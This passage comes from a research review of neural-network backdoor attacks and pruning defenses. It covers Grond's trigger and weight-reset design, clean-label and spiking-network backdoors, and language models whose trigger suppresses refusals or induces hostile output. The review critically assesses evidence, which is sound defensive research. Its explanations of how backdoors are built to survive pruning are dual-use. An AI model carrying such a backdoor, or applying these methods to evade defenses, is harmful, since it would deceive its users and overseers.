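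A defender can't use this method, because computing TAC and choosing the threshold both require the trigger. The test also doesn't settle the dormant-neuron premise, because Xu and colleagues did not report how active the deleted neurons were on clean images.

### How Grond is built

The attacker in Grond controls both the data and the training process, then supplies the trained network to the victim. The attack combines an unusual trigger with an extra step during training.

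To make the trigger, the attacker first trains an ordinary classifier $f_{sur}$ on clean data. The attacker then searches for a single faint pattern $\delta$ that pushes any image toward the target class $t$ in that classifier:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(f_{sur}(x+\delta),\, t)]$$

On CIFAR-10, the target class is "bird", and the pattern changes no pixel by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker adds the pattern only to pictures of birds and keeps their correct labels. At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the 5,000 bird pictures in the training set contain it. Because the pattern already contains features that a clean classifier associates with birds, Xu and colleagues expect the network to need fewer conspicuous changes to learn the backdoor.

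The extra step is called adversarial backdoor injection. After every pass through the training data, the attacker computes the same kind of bound that channel Lipschitz pruning uses, which limits how strongly a channel can respond to changes in its input. Channels with unusually high bounds get the average weights of their layer:

$$\theta_l^{(k)} \leftarrow \mathrm{mean}(\theta_l) \quad \text{if} \quad \sigma(\theta_l^{(k)}) > \mathrm{mean}(\sigma(\theta_l)) + u\,\mathrm{std}(\sigma(\theta_l))$$

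Here $\theta_l^{(k)}$ denotes the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the bound, and $u$ is 3. Xu and colleagues tried setting the weights to zero instead, but training failed to converge.

Suppose 511 channels in a layer have a bound of 1 and one channel, which carries the backdoor, has a bound of 10. The cutoff is about 2.2, so the attacker resets that channel, and the network has to relearn the backdoor in the next pass. If the network relearns it using 60 channels with a bound of 2 each, the cutoff is about 2.1 and the attacker resets none of them. Over 200 passes, training therefore favors a backdoor made of many small contributions.

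The reset uses neither the trigger nor clean images. It flattens every channel that stands out, whatever that channel does, and does not reward the network for putting the backdoor in neurons that clean images use. This makes it quite different from the entanglement losses of Jia and colleagues or Zhong and colleagues. Because the reset closely imitates channel Lipschitz pruning, Grond's resistance to that defense is unsurprising.

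### Results against pruning and FT-SAM

Xu and colleagues tested Grond with the same four pruning rules and the same type of network as the twelve existing attacks. They also tried FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defense. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

| Defense | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.43 / 98.04 | 94.26 / 93.51 | 94.36 / 92.91 |
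| Fine-pruning | 93.09 / 99.73 | 93.31 / 96.32 | 93.32 / 90.96 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 91.43 / 94.01 | 92.94 / 91.48 | 93.87 / 84.04 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 93.29 / 87.89 | 94.33 / 87.56 | 94.52 / 86.82 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 91.83 / 85.22 | 92.13 / 94.87 | 91.99 / 84.63 |
| FT-SAM | 92.02 / 80.07 | 92.83 / 79.17 | 92.34 / 76.92 |

Grond survived every defense in the table. At 5% poisoning, its success rate averaged 91.7% across the four pruning rules, compared with 84.5% for Narcissus, the most resistant existing attack.

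These failures don't prove that the backdoor was inseparable. Channel Lipschitz pruning lowered clean accuracy by only 0.14 points at 5% poisoning and slightly raised it at the lower rates. Xu and colleagues compared the last block's weights before and after this defense and found that it had singled out a few backdoor neurons in a BadNets network but none in Grond's. Because the defense found almost nothing to delete, its failure doesn't show what would happen if a defender deleted the right neurons.

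FT-SAM comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes a backdoored network. They observed that neurons related to the backdoor tend to have large weights, and they designed FT-SAM to shrink those weights. It uses sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights $\theta$ whose clean loss stays low even after the worst small disturbance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

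At each step, the defender moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the clean loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The gradient at the shifted weights can be large even when the network already fits the clean data, so this method can change the network more.

FT-SAM cut the success rates of ten of the twelve existing attacks to below 6%. The other two, Adap-blend and Narcissus, still succeeded 22.4% and 24.0% of the time, while Grond succeeded 80.07% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Grond's reset step, which had already reduced the outlying weights that FT-SAM targets. Their measurements fit this explanation. FT-SAM changed a few neurons in a BadNets network far more than the rest, but in a Grond network the changes were smaller and no such group stood out.

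### The reset step and the trigger both matter

To isolate the effect of the reset step, Xu and colleagues trained networks with Grond's trigger but without the resets. They made this comparison on ResNet-18 and InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Network | Resets | No defense | Channel Lipschitz pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
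| ResNet-18 | No | 98.61 | 3.97 | 51.77 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 98.04 | 87.89 | 80.07 |
| InceptionNeXt | No | 96.81 | 96.57 | 2.37 |
| InceptionNeXt | Yes | 96.86 | 96.87 | 92.02 |

The resets greatly helped the backdoor survive FT-SAM on InceptionNeXt (2.37% attack success without them, 92.02% with them) and channel Lipschitz pruning on ResNet-18. They lowered clean accuracy by less than one point in both networks. Channel Lipschitz pruning failed on InceptionNeXt even without the resets, so that result doesn't show whether spreading the backdoor helps.

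The resets alone weren't enough for the backdoor to survive FT-SAM. In another experiment on a small InceptionNeXt, Xu and colleagues kept the resets but made the trigger using a ResNet-18, and FT-SAM cut attack success to 2.17%. With a trigger made on the same type of network as the victim, attack success after FT-SAM was 90.14%. On DenseNet121, another convolutional network, FT-SAM cut Grond's attack success to between 17% and 24%, whichever network had produced the trigger.

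Changing the trigger also weakened the attack. Xu and colleagues kept the reset step but pasted a tiny picture of a car onto training images of airplanes, the target class in this test. FT-SAM lowered the success rate from 94.4% to 31.4%. They also added Grond's original trigger to images of any class and relabeled them as the target class. With 5% of the images poisoned, FT-SAM removed this backdoor completely, but with 0.5% poisoned, the attack still worked 99.0% of the time. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on the trigger, the labels and the poisoning rate, as well as on how evenly training spreads it across neurons.

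AdvDoor is a useful comparison because Xu and colleagues gave it the same trigger and target class as Grond, without the resets. FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's success rate to 1.2% on CIFAR-10. On 200 classes from ImageNet, AdvDoor kept a 98.9% success rate, slightly higher than Grond's 95.1%. The defense was weaker there because Xu and colleagues shortened the retraining after FT-SAM's default settings lowered clean accuracy to 46.5%. Grond's high success rate on ImageNet therefore isn't clear evidence that spreading the backdoor protected it.

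Xu and colleagues also added the resets to ten existing attacks and applied adversarial neuron pruning. The resets made the backdoors of BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend much harder to remove, but helped WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp only a little. Xu and colleagues suspect that these last three attacks change the image so slightly that the network needs a few strongly responding neurons to detect the trigger.

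### Shared neurons or a thin spread?

Deleting the neurons with the highest TAC, which removed the ten existing backdoors, is the test most relevant to sharing. When Xu and colleagues did this to a Grond network, clean accuracy fell. They conclude that the backdoor neurons aren't easily distinguishable from clean ones, and that Grond spreads the backdoor over more neurons. Either of these alone could explain the loss of accuracy.

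Suppose the attack works as long as the neurons carrying it raise the bird score by at least 10 in total. In one network, 20 neurons raise it by 1 each, and they are shared in the ordinary sense because clean accuracy also depends heavily on every one of them. The defender has to delete 11 to stop the attack, and each deletion hurts clean predictions.

In another network, 400 of the layer's 512 neurons each raise the score by 0.05, and clean accuracy hardly depends on any single one. The defender now has to delete 201 neurons, and clean accuracy may still fall simply because the network has lost so much of the layer.

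Knowing how many neurons were deleted would help to tell these networks apart, as would a control that deletes the same number at random. If random deletions reduce clean accuracy as much as deleting the high-TAC neurons, the drop comes from the number of neurons removed. If deleting the high-TAC neurons reduces it much more, those neurons matter more than most to the clean task. Measuring how deletions change the clean and backdoor losses would then show whether the same neurons matter to both. In the first network, both losses should rise noticeably when one neuron is deleted. In the second, deleting one neuron would barely change either loss, so it would be necessary to delete increasingly large groups. Xu and colleagues report neither the random control nor these loss changes.

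TAC may also be a poor guide to Grond's backdoor neurons. The attacker designs the trigger to look like a bird to a clean classifier, so it probably changes the activations of bird-detecting neurons in any network. Deleting those neurons would make the network worse at recognizing birds even if the backdoor used different ones. Measuring clean accuracy for each class would show whether this happened. Birds are a tenth of the test images, so if accuracy fell only on birds, overall accuracy could fall by at most 10 points. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AdvDoor used the same trigger and target class, and deleting its high-TAC neurons worked.

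Some of the other results suggest that the backdoor is spread thinly across many neurons. The reset step flattens channels regardless of what they do, and it made even the BadNets backdoor harder to prune, although that backdoor's trigger is a small patch that has little in common with the features of ordinary images. Xu and colleagues also added random noise to the scale and shift values that follow each convolution. At the highest noise level, the Grond network's clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, while attack success rose from 98.0% to 99.7%. If the backdoor depended on the same neurons as clean predictions, and in the same way, we would expect the noise to lower attack success too. But Wu and Wang found that disturbing a backdoored network can itself push images toward the target class, which may hide damage to the backdoor.

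A defense called confusion training provides some evidence for shared features. The defender trains a new network on the poisoned data and on clean images with random labels. The random labels disrupt the network's learning of ordinary features but leave the link between the trigger and the target class intact. The defender then flags any training image that the network still labels correctly. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, confusion training found all 1,250 BadNets images but only 115 of 1,250 Grond images. Xu and colleagues explain that Grond's trigger relies on the target class's ordinary features, so disrupting those features also disrupts the backdoor.

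At 5% poisoning, however, the same defense found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images. At that rate, the network could evidently learn the trigger even when random labels disrupted the clean features. The defender trains this network without the reset step, so the result doesn't show which neurons the finished Grond network uses.

A thin spread across many neurons seems to explain Grond's resistance to pruning better than sharing with clean features does, though some sharing is likely too. If hundreds of neurons in a layer carry the backdoor, many of them probably also help classify clean images. We don't yet know whether a defender could find a removable set among them, because deleting neurons in order of TAC tests only one sequence of sets.

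### Comparing the trigger's effect with a clean network

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained Grond again alongside nine other attacks. Two of the researchers, Xu and Picek, had also designed Grond, so this isn't a fully independent check. The study introduces a score that partly corrects for triggers that would change a neuron's activation in any network. For channel $k$ of the last convolutional layer, it is

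$$\mathrm{TUP}_k = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_k^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_k^{\text{clean}}} \times \mathrm{UCLC}_k$$

The fraction is the trigger's effect in the backdoored network divided by its effect in a clean network trained on the same data. If the trigger changes a bird-detecting neuron by 3 in both networks, the fraction is 1, and the high TAC doesn't indicate a backdoor. If the change is 3 in the backdoored network and 0.3 in the clean one, the fraction is 10. UCLC is the channel Lipschitz bound.

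On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the average score was 1.87 for Grond, 2.15 for Narcissus, 3.68 for Blend and 16.2 for BadNets. Grond's scores stayed between 1.68 and 1.87 over 15 training runs with three target classes, whereas the lowest score among 28 networks with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Bpp backdoors was 3.61.

The low score supports the view that Grond has no small group of strongly responding channels, but it doesn't show that the channels serve both tasks. The score is also low partly because the reset step lowers the bound, whether or not the trigger's effect is small. The fraction alone would be more informative. Tajalli and colleagues treat the bound as an estimate of a channel's influence on later layers, but as Zheng and colleagues defined it, the bound depends on the weights leading into the channel, not on how later layers use its output.

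TAC alone didn't distinguish Grond from other attacks. Grond's highest TAC in the last convolutional layer was 2.43, compared with 3.05 for Blend and 3.90 for BadNets. But with 0.3% of the images poisoned, Narcissus had a lower maximum than Grond (2.15 against 2.30) and a much higher success rate (98.9% against 76.6%). Tajalli and colleagues also found that TAC typically varied by about 17% between training runs of the same attack, which is a reason to be careful with plots of single networks.

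The reset step may leave its own trace. The largest channel Lipschitz bound in Grond's CIFAR-10 network was 3.60, compared with 6.09 in a network without a backdoor, and it never exceeded 4.60 in the 15 repeated runs. A defender who knows what is normal for a given type of network could treat it as suspicious if its channel bounds are unusually even, although this wouldn't show which neurons to delete. This check might not work on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, Grond's bound was slightly above the clean network's.

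Tajalli and colleagues also measured overlap between whole representations. They plotted the network's features in two dimensions, added the spreads of the poisoned images and the clean target-class images, and divided the sum by the distance between the two groups' centers. A higher ratio means more overlap. For Grond, the ratio rose from 0.87 at 5% poisoning to 5.81 at 0.3%, while for BadNets it hardly changed (0.57 and 0.63). The plotting method distorts distances, but the change for Grond is large.

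This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that features mix more at low poisoning rates. Yet the extra mixing doesn't seem to have made Grond harder to prune. In the original tests, the four pruning rules lowered its success rate by the same average, 6.3 points, at 5% and 0.5% poisoning. A backdoor whose representations are more similar to clean ones is therefore not always more resistant to pruning.

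### What the attacker needs

A 2025 survey of defense evaluation, also titled *SoK*, describes Grond as stealthy in its images, features and weights. Tajalli and colleagues found it the least conspicuous of the ten attacks in its weights, but not in its images or features, and its backdoor was often weaker than the others. At the highest poisoning rate tested on each dataset, Grond succeeded 92.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, 76.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, 60.2% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 58.7% on CIFAR-100. A backdoor that fails on about two images in five may leave fewer traces simply because the network learned it poorly.

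The evidence about individual neurons is narrower than the evidence about attack success. Xu and colleagues measured TAC only in the last block of ResNet-18. They also tested Grond on transformers, treating each attention head (a unit that combines information from different parts of the image) as a neuron and halving the weights of heads that stood out. Attack success stayed above 90% after FT-SAM in all eight of these networks. But Xu and colleagues give no results for transformers trained without the halving, so it isn't clear that the attack survived because the backdoor was spread across heads.

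Grond also requires control over training, since the attacker has to change the weights after every pass. Xu and colleagues tried to achieve the same effect through the data alone. They dropped the resets and also added triggered images to the other classes, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. The version that best preserved the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time before pruning and 5.8% after channel Lipschitz pruning, so poisoning the data in this way did not provide Grond's resistance.

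## Clean-label triggers tested against pruning

Grond and Narcissus both use clean-label poisoning, in which every triggered training image belongs to the target class. Two studies from July 2026 report that clean-label backdoors survive pruning. One of them attributes this to the labels, arguing that the network learns the trigger and the target class from the same images, so it uses the same neurons for both.

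### Why correct labels might lead to sharing

Training changes a ReLU neuron's weights only on inputs that make the neuron fire. Suppose the target class is "bird". In ordinary poisoning, a training image might show a cat with a trigger and be labeled "bird". Neurons that detect birds mostly don't fire on this image, so training has to build a response to the trigger in other neurons. In clean-label poisoning, the image with the trigger shows a bird, so the bird neurons already fire. Training can strengthen their connections to the trigger until the trigger alone makes them fire.

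But a network that already recognizes the bird gains little by learning the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put a patch trigger only on images of the target class. Even at a 25% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one target class. They then made the poisoned images harder to recognize, either by blending them toward another class with an image generator or by adding noise that misleads a trained classifier. With these changes, the network relied on the trigger and the attack worked.

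This remedy weakens the case that triggers share neurons with clean features. If a poisoned bird no longer looks much like a bird to the network, fewer bird neurons fire and the network has to rely more on the trigger to learn the label. *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack with a fixed pattern, likewise needs a trigger that causes a "sufficiently distinctive and consistent feature shift". A trigger like Grond's, which already resembles the target class to a clean network, seems more likely to activate the neurons that clean features use.

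Deleting the neurons that responded most to the trigger removed the backdoors planted by two clean-label attacks, LC and Narcissus, which also counts against a general rule.

### A trigger made of timing

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues tested clean-label triggers on spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous values. At each time step $\tau$, a neuron adds its input $X[\tau]$ to what remains of its stored potential $V$:

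$$H[\tau] = \beta V[\tau-1] + X[\tau]$$

If $H$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its potential resets. Otherwise, a fraction $\beta$ of $H$ carries over to the next step. Suppose the threshold is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Two inputs of 0.6 in successive steps raise $H$ to 0.6 and then 0.9, so the neuron does not fire. If both arrive in the same step, $H$ is 1.2 and the neuron fires.

The data come from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate event. The researchers divided each recording into 16 time steps, and their triggers change when events occur without adding events, removing them or changing their pixels. "Concentrate" packs all events into one step, "front-load" moves them into the first four, and "shift" moves them eight steps later, wrapping around to the start. The researchers first trained each network on clean data, then continued training with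 the trigger in 10% of the target-class recordings (50% for gestures, where the target class had only 97 recordings).

The experiments used three datasets: handwritten digits (N-MNIST), hand gestures (DVS-Gesture) and recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures (CIFAR10-DVS). A convolutional network and a small transformer were each trained three times on each dataset. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success in percent. The last column gives the fall in attack success after pruning, in percentage points, with its standard error.

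| Data and network | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, concentrate | Attack success, concentrate | Attack success, front-load | Fall after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 99 | 99 | 100 | 69 | 0 ± 0 |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 78 | 77 | 84 | 73 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 93 | 70 | 100 | 53 | 0 ± 0 |
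| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 62 | 54 | 78 | 100 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 60 | 49 | 63 | 100 | 28 ± 27 |

Shift succeeded at most 22% of the time. A clean N-MNIST network classified at most 1.2% of triggered inputs as the target class, so the attack worked because of the poisoning, not the retiming.

Riaño and colleagues pruned the last spiking layer before the output using the procedure of Liu and colleagues, measuring activity by average firing rate. They deleted about 1% of the layer at a time, least active neurons first, and stopped at the same 4-point loss of clean accuracy. They don't report how many neurons this removed from layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, or which trigger the pruned networks had. The trigger was probably concentrate, because the three rows with no change are the ones where concentrate succeeded every time in all three runs.

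They attribute the larger falls to variation between runs. With three runs, a standard error almost as large as the average usually means that one run accounts for nearly all of the effect. The last row is consistent with a fall of about 80 points in one run and almost none in the other two. If so, pruning removed most of the backdoor from one network within the 4-point limit, and that backdoor was largely separable.

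The three unchanged rows are good evidence against the dormant-neuron premise in this layer. By the time clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points, pruning should have removed all the neurons that never fire on clean data, yet the attacks worked as well as before.

### Did clean labels cause the survival?

Riaño and colleagues argue that because a clean-label attacker never edits the weights, the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use. But no data-poisoning attack edits the weights, whether or not the attacker changes labels. Gu and colleagues' original attack used data poisoning, and they found neurons that seemed to respond only to the trigger. Training on poisoned data can change any neuron that a triggered input activates, including neurons that clean inputs don't activate.

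The order of training is another possible cause. The gesture networks made 54 passes through clean data before 10 passes with the trigger, so most of their neurons may already have been responding to clean features when the trigger first appeared. The trigger could then share neurons with those features even when the labels were changed.

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), tested pruning on spiking networks whose poisoned examples had changed labels. They deleted 80% of the last convolutional layer in N-MNIST networks with seven triggers. Average attack success was still between 69% and 99%, while clean accuracy fell from about 99% to between 79% and 94%. Backdoors in spiking networks can therefore survive pruning even when the attack changes labels, although the two studies used different triggers and pruned different layers by different amounts.

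*Temporal Poisoning* also left out the retraining stage of fine-pruning. Riaño and colleagues expected retraining to restore clean accuracy rather than remove a backdoor that pruning had failed to isolate. Their earlier results give reason to doubt this. With a trigger that stayed in place throughout the recording, attack success on N-MNIST was 99.4% after pruning and 99.9% after retraining alone, but 33.0% after both. *Flashy Backdoor* suggests that pruning leaves less room for the backdoor and so focuses retraining on the neurons that carry it. The drop in clean accuracy to 88.6% after pruning may also have helped, by giving retraining more errors to correct and so larger changes to make. However, a full-frame flash in six time steps still succeeded 99.95% of the time after both pruning and retraining.

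*Temporal Poisoning* also applies Spectral Signatures, a method for detecting poisoned training data, to the pruned layer. The method finds the direction in which the layer's average firing rates vary most across target-class samples. In the convolutional networks for digits and gestures, this direction perfectly separated the concentrated samples from clean ones. The trigger therefore had a distinct effect on the layer, even in the digit network, where pruning achieved nothing. The backdoor could have used separate neurons that were also active on clean data, or a different combination of the same neurons. In the other four cases, the method didn't reliably separate the two groups.

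### Can spiking networks spare any neurons?

Pruning might fail in spiking networks because deleting neurons damages clean accuracy before it affects the backdoor, regardless of which neurons carry the backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* that "nearly every neuron is indispensable" because these networks encode information in the precise timing of pulses. If that were right, the results in *Temporal Poisoning* would provide almost no evidence about whether backdoor triggers share neurons with clean features.

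Li and colleagues ran no pruning test but cite *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), where pruning sharply reduced clean accuracy and left attack success high. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because *Sneaky Spikes* at one point describes the defense as deleting the most active neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues deleted the least active first. If the *Sneaky Spikes* experiments did delete the most active neurons first, clean accuracy would collapse early in almost any network.

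The results in *Flashy Backdoor* count strongly against the claim. Deleting 80% of the last convolutional layer cut clean accuracy to between 11% and 48% on gestures and CIFAR10-DVS. But after two to four passes of retraining without the deleted neurons, accuracy recovered to within about 6 points of its original level on both datasets and within 1 point on N-MNIST. The networks could evidently do their clean task with a fifth of that layer once the remaining weights had adjusted.

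In *BadSNN*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) tried other pruning rules on spiking networks that classify ordinary pictures. Channel Lipschitz pruning cut a patch backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 34.9%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.3%. The backdoor therefore relied on at least some neurons that the clean task didn't need. The same rule barely affected Blend or WaNet backdoors, so the patch result is evidence only about that one network.

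The attack by Miah and colleagues also keeps correct labels, but the attacker controls training. The attacker trains the network on some target-class images twice, once normally and once with a higher firing threshold, and later uses a trigger that produces unusual numbers of pulses. Miah and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is entangled with clean neurons because pruning failed to remove it. On CIFAR-100, adversarial neuron pruning left attack success at 100% and clean accuracy at 1.07%. A network that gives the target class for every input would have almost exactly the same scores, so the 100% doesn't show that a working backdoor survived. On the same dataset, channel Lipschitz pruning cut attack success from 74.2% to 6.7% and raised clean accuracy from 61.2% to 66.7%, which is hard to reconcile with entanglement.

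### A backdoor that unlearning activates

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on ordinary ResNet-18 networks in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*. Their backdoor stays inactive until the network's owner performs machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples, for instance after a request to delete personal data. They call the backdoor "dormant" before unlearning, but the term describes the attack's behavior, not the activity of any neurons.

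The attacker contributes two kinds of correctly labeled images. Some belong to the target class and contain a trigger. Others come from different classes and contain the trigger plus a second faint pattern. Training on these camouflage images makes the network ignore the trigger. The attacker then asks the owner to delete some of the camouflage images. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested against pruning, the owner responds by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on those images.

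| Dataset | State of the backdoor | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Inactive | 93.35 | 12.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Activated | 83.24 | 87.87 |
| ImageNet-10 | Inactive | 83.21 | 14.35 |
| ImageNet-10 | Activated | 76.50 | 82.13 |

They then pruned the neurons least active on clean images. In the inactive networks, attack success stayed low as they pruned, so pruning didn't activate the backdoor. In the activated networks, it stayed high until they had removed many neurons, and by then clean accuracy had also dropped substantially. They show these results as curves, without numerical values, and don't mention retraining the pruned networks.

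This resembles the result for the pruning-aware attack and suggests that the backdoor didn't depend on the least active neurons. It is weak evidence that clean labels caused the trigger to share neurons with clean features, because there was no version with changed labels to compare. Unlearning had also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 10 points before pruning began, which may have made the network less tolerant of pruning. A better test would have been to prune after another unlearning method, which retrains part of the system without the deleted images. That method raised attack success from 8.9% to 89.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

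One of their control experiments suggests that the clean and backdoor tasks were partly separate. They trained a network with the trigger but no camouflage, then made it unlearn randomly chosen clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.7%, while attack success rose from 60.7% to 83.6%. As with the random noise added to Grond's network, damage to the clean task didn't weaken the backdoor. The backdoor could still share neurons with the target class, because damage to the features of other classes would make it easier for the trigger to change the network's prediction to the target class.

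### The missing measurement

None of these clean-label studies measures what individual neurons contribute to each task. Like the tests of Grond, they neither delete neurons at random as a control nor record how deletions change the clean and backdoor losses.

In spiking networks, researchers would also need to record when neurons fire. A neuron that fires four times in 16 steps has the same average rate whether the spikes are spread out or bunched together, so the average rate can hide a response to a timing trigger.

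To test whether clean labels cause the sharing, researchers would have to train two networks with the same trigger, number of poisoned examples and training schedule. In one network the triggered examples would come from the target class, and in the other they would come from different classes but carry the target label. If clean labels cause the sharing, more neurons should affect the loss on both clean and triggered examples in the clean-label network.

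## Pruning tests on backdoored language models

Most of the backdoors discussed so far make a network choose a wrong label. A backdoor in a language model can change everything the model writes. The trigger may make the model help with a request it would normally refuse, or answer ordinary questions in a hostile tone. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned models with both kinds of backdoor. They report that pruning could weaken the backdoor that bypassed refusals faster than it reduced general knowledge, but could not do the same for the one that caused a hostile tone.

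### Neurons, attention heads and features

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predict the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to these numbers, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each token separately. The MLP's hidden units are its neurons.

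In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

$$a = \mathrm{silu}(w_g \cdot h)\,(w_u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after rescaling, and $w_g$ and $w_u$ are the neuron's two sets of weights. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation $a$ and adds the result to the stream. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it almost never outputs exactly zero, and its activation can be negative. If $w_g \cdot h$ is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when $w_u \cdot h$ is 3 and about −5.3 when $w_u \cdot h$ is −3. A neuron that did each of these on half of all prompts would average zero despite always being active. An average near zero is therefore weaker evidence of dormancy here than in a ReLU network, unless one averages the activations' absolute values.

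Researchers also work with features, which they find by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's residual stream. The autoencoder learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many neurons may contribute to it. Researchers remove a feature by subtracting its direction from the residual stream. This can remove one task without removing another, even when deleting neurons can't.

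### Removing heads, layers and weights

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. With a refusal-suppression backdoor, a trigger such as the word "pls" makes the model comply with harmful requests. With a sentiment backdoor, the trigger makes the model's answers strongly negative.

They expected pruning to destroy a backdoor before it destroyed general ability. A model learns its general abilities from varied text, and many pathways contribute to each one. A backdoor comes from narrow fine-tuning, so it might occupy a small circuit.

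They tried five kinds of pruning: removing whole attention heads, removing whole MLP layers, deleting the smallest weights in the model, deleting the smallest weights in each layer, and deleting weights at random. They tested each at four levels, from 0% to 90%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The unpruned models scored about 0.58 on it. The table shows approximate averages after pruning 50%.

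| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Attention heads | 21 | 10 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | MLP layers | 21 | 7 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | Single weights | 21 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment | Heads or MLP layers | 46 | 26 | 0.44 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal suppression uses a sparser circuit than general knowledge does, and that the sentiment backdoor is at least as spread out as general knowledge.

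The contrast is smaller after correcting for guessing. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. Measured from that level, removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced the refusal-suppression models' knowledge by 39% to 45%. Removing heads reduced their attack success by 52%, and removing MLP layers reduced it by 67%. In the sentiment models, knowledge and attack success both fell by a little over 40%. Only the result for MLP layers clearly separates the two backdoors, and these figures are averages without error ranges.

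Damage to the model can also lower the refusal-suppression score. An attack counts as successful only if the answer carries out the harmful request, so the attack fails on a model that can no longer write usable instructions, even if the backdoor still works. Some of the original 21% may also not come from the backdoor, since compliance without the trigger ranged from 0% to 45% among the strongest refusal-suppression backdoors for each of the six models.

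For sentiment, the attack success rate may instead be overstated. With 90% pruned, it rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24, the level of guessing. A model this damaged probably writes nonsense, which an automated judge of tone might label as negative. We saw a similar problem with the spiking network that had a 100% attack success rate and a clean accuracy of 1%. Testing the pruned models without the trigger would help, because equally negative answers would show that the pruning was responsible and not the backdoor.

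MMLU may not show all the damage pruning does, because it is a multiple-choice test. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models by pushing their activations in chosen directions. They found that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm this does to a model's written answers.

None of the five pruning rules ranks neurons by their activity on clean prompts, so the experiment doesn't test the dormant-neuron premise. It is also a coarse test of separability. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and removing it would damage both the backdoor and the clean tasks even if they used different neurons in that layer. The sentiment result therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor shares neurons with clean behavior.

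### Why the behavior might matter

Refusal suppression could still plausibly be easier to prune. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well be able to do so. The backdoor only has to interfere with the decision to refuse, and the neurons that produce the model's other answers can then produce this one. A sentiment backdoor has to affect word choice throughout an answer, whatever the subject, so it may need to act through more of the model.

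On this account, both backdoors share most of their neurons with clean behavior, since both need the model's grammar and knowledge. But only refusal suppression has a small part of its own that a defender can remove.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found some support for this in the internal representations of backdoored models. They compared how Llama-2-7B-Chat represented harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. Early in the network, the two harmful groups looked alike. By layer 31, close to the output, requests with the trigger looked more like harmless requests than harmful ones. The trigger seems to put the model into the state it is normally in when it answers an ordinary question. But any successful way of getting around the model's refusals might cause the same shift, because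 a model that is about to answer differs internally from one that is about to refuse.

A sentiment backdoor could also have a small removable part. Most language models can already write a hostile review when asked, so the trigger might only need to activate that ability. A fairer comparison of the two behaviors would prune individual neurons chosen for their response to the trigger.

### Weakening a small set of neurons

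Li and colleagues chose neurons in this way, though only for backdoors that suppress refusals. Their defense, DeCNIP, starts by searching for a substitute trigger: three tokens that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It then computes each neuron's average activation on ordinary requests, $\bar a_n$, and on harmful requests with the substitute trigger, $\bar a_t$. A neuron counts as critical if both averages are positive and

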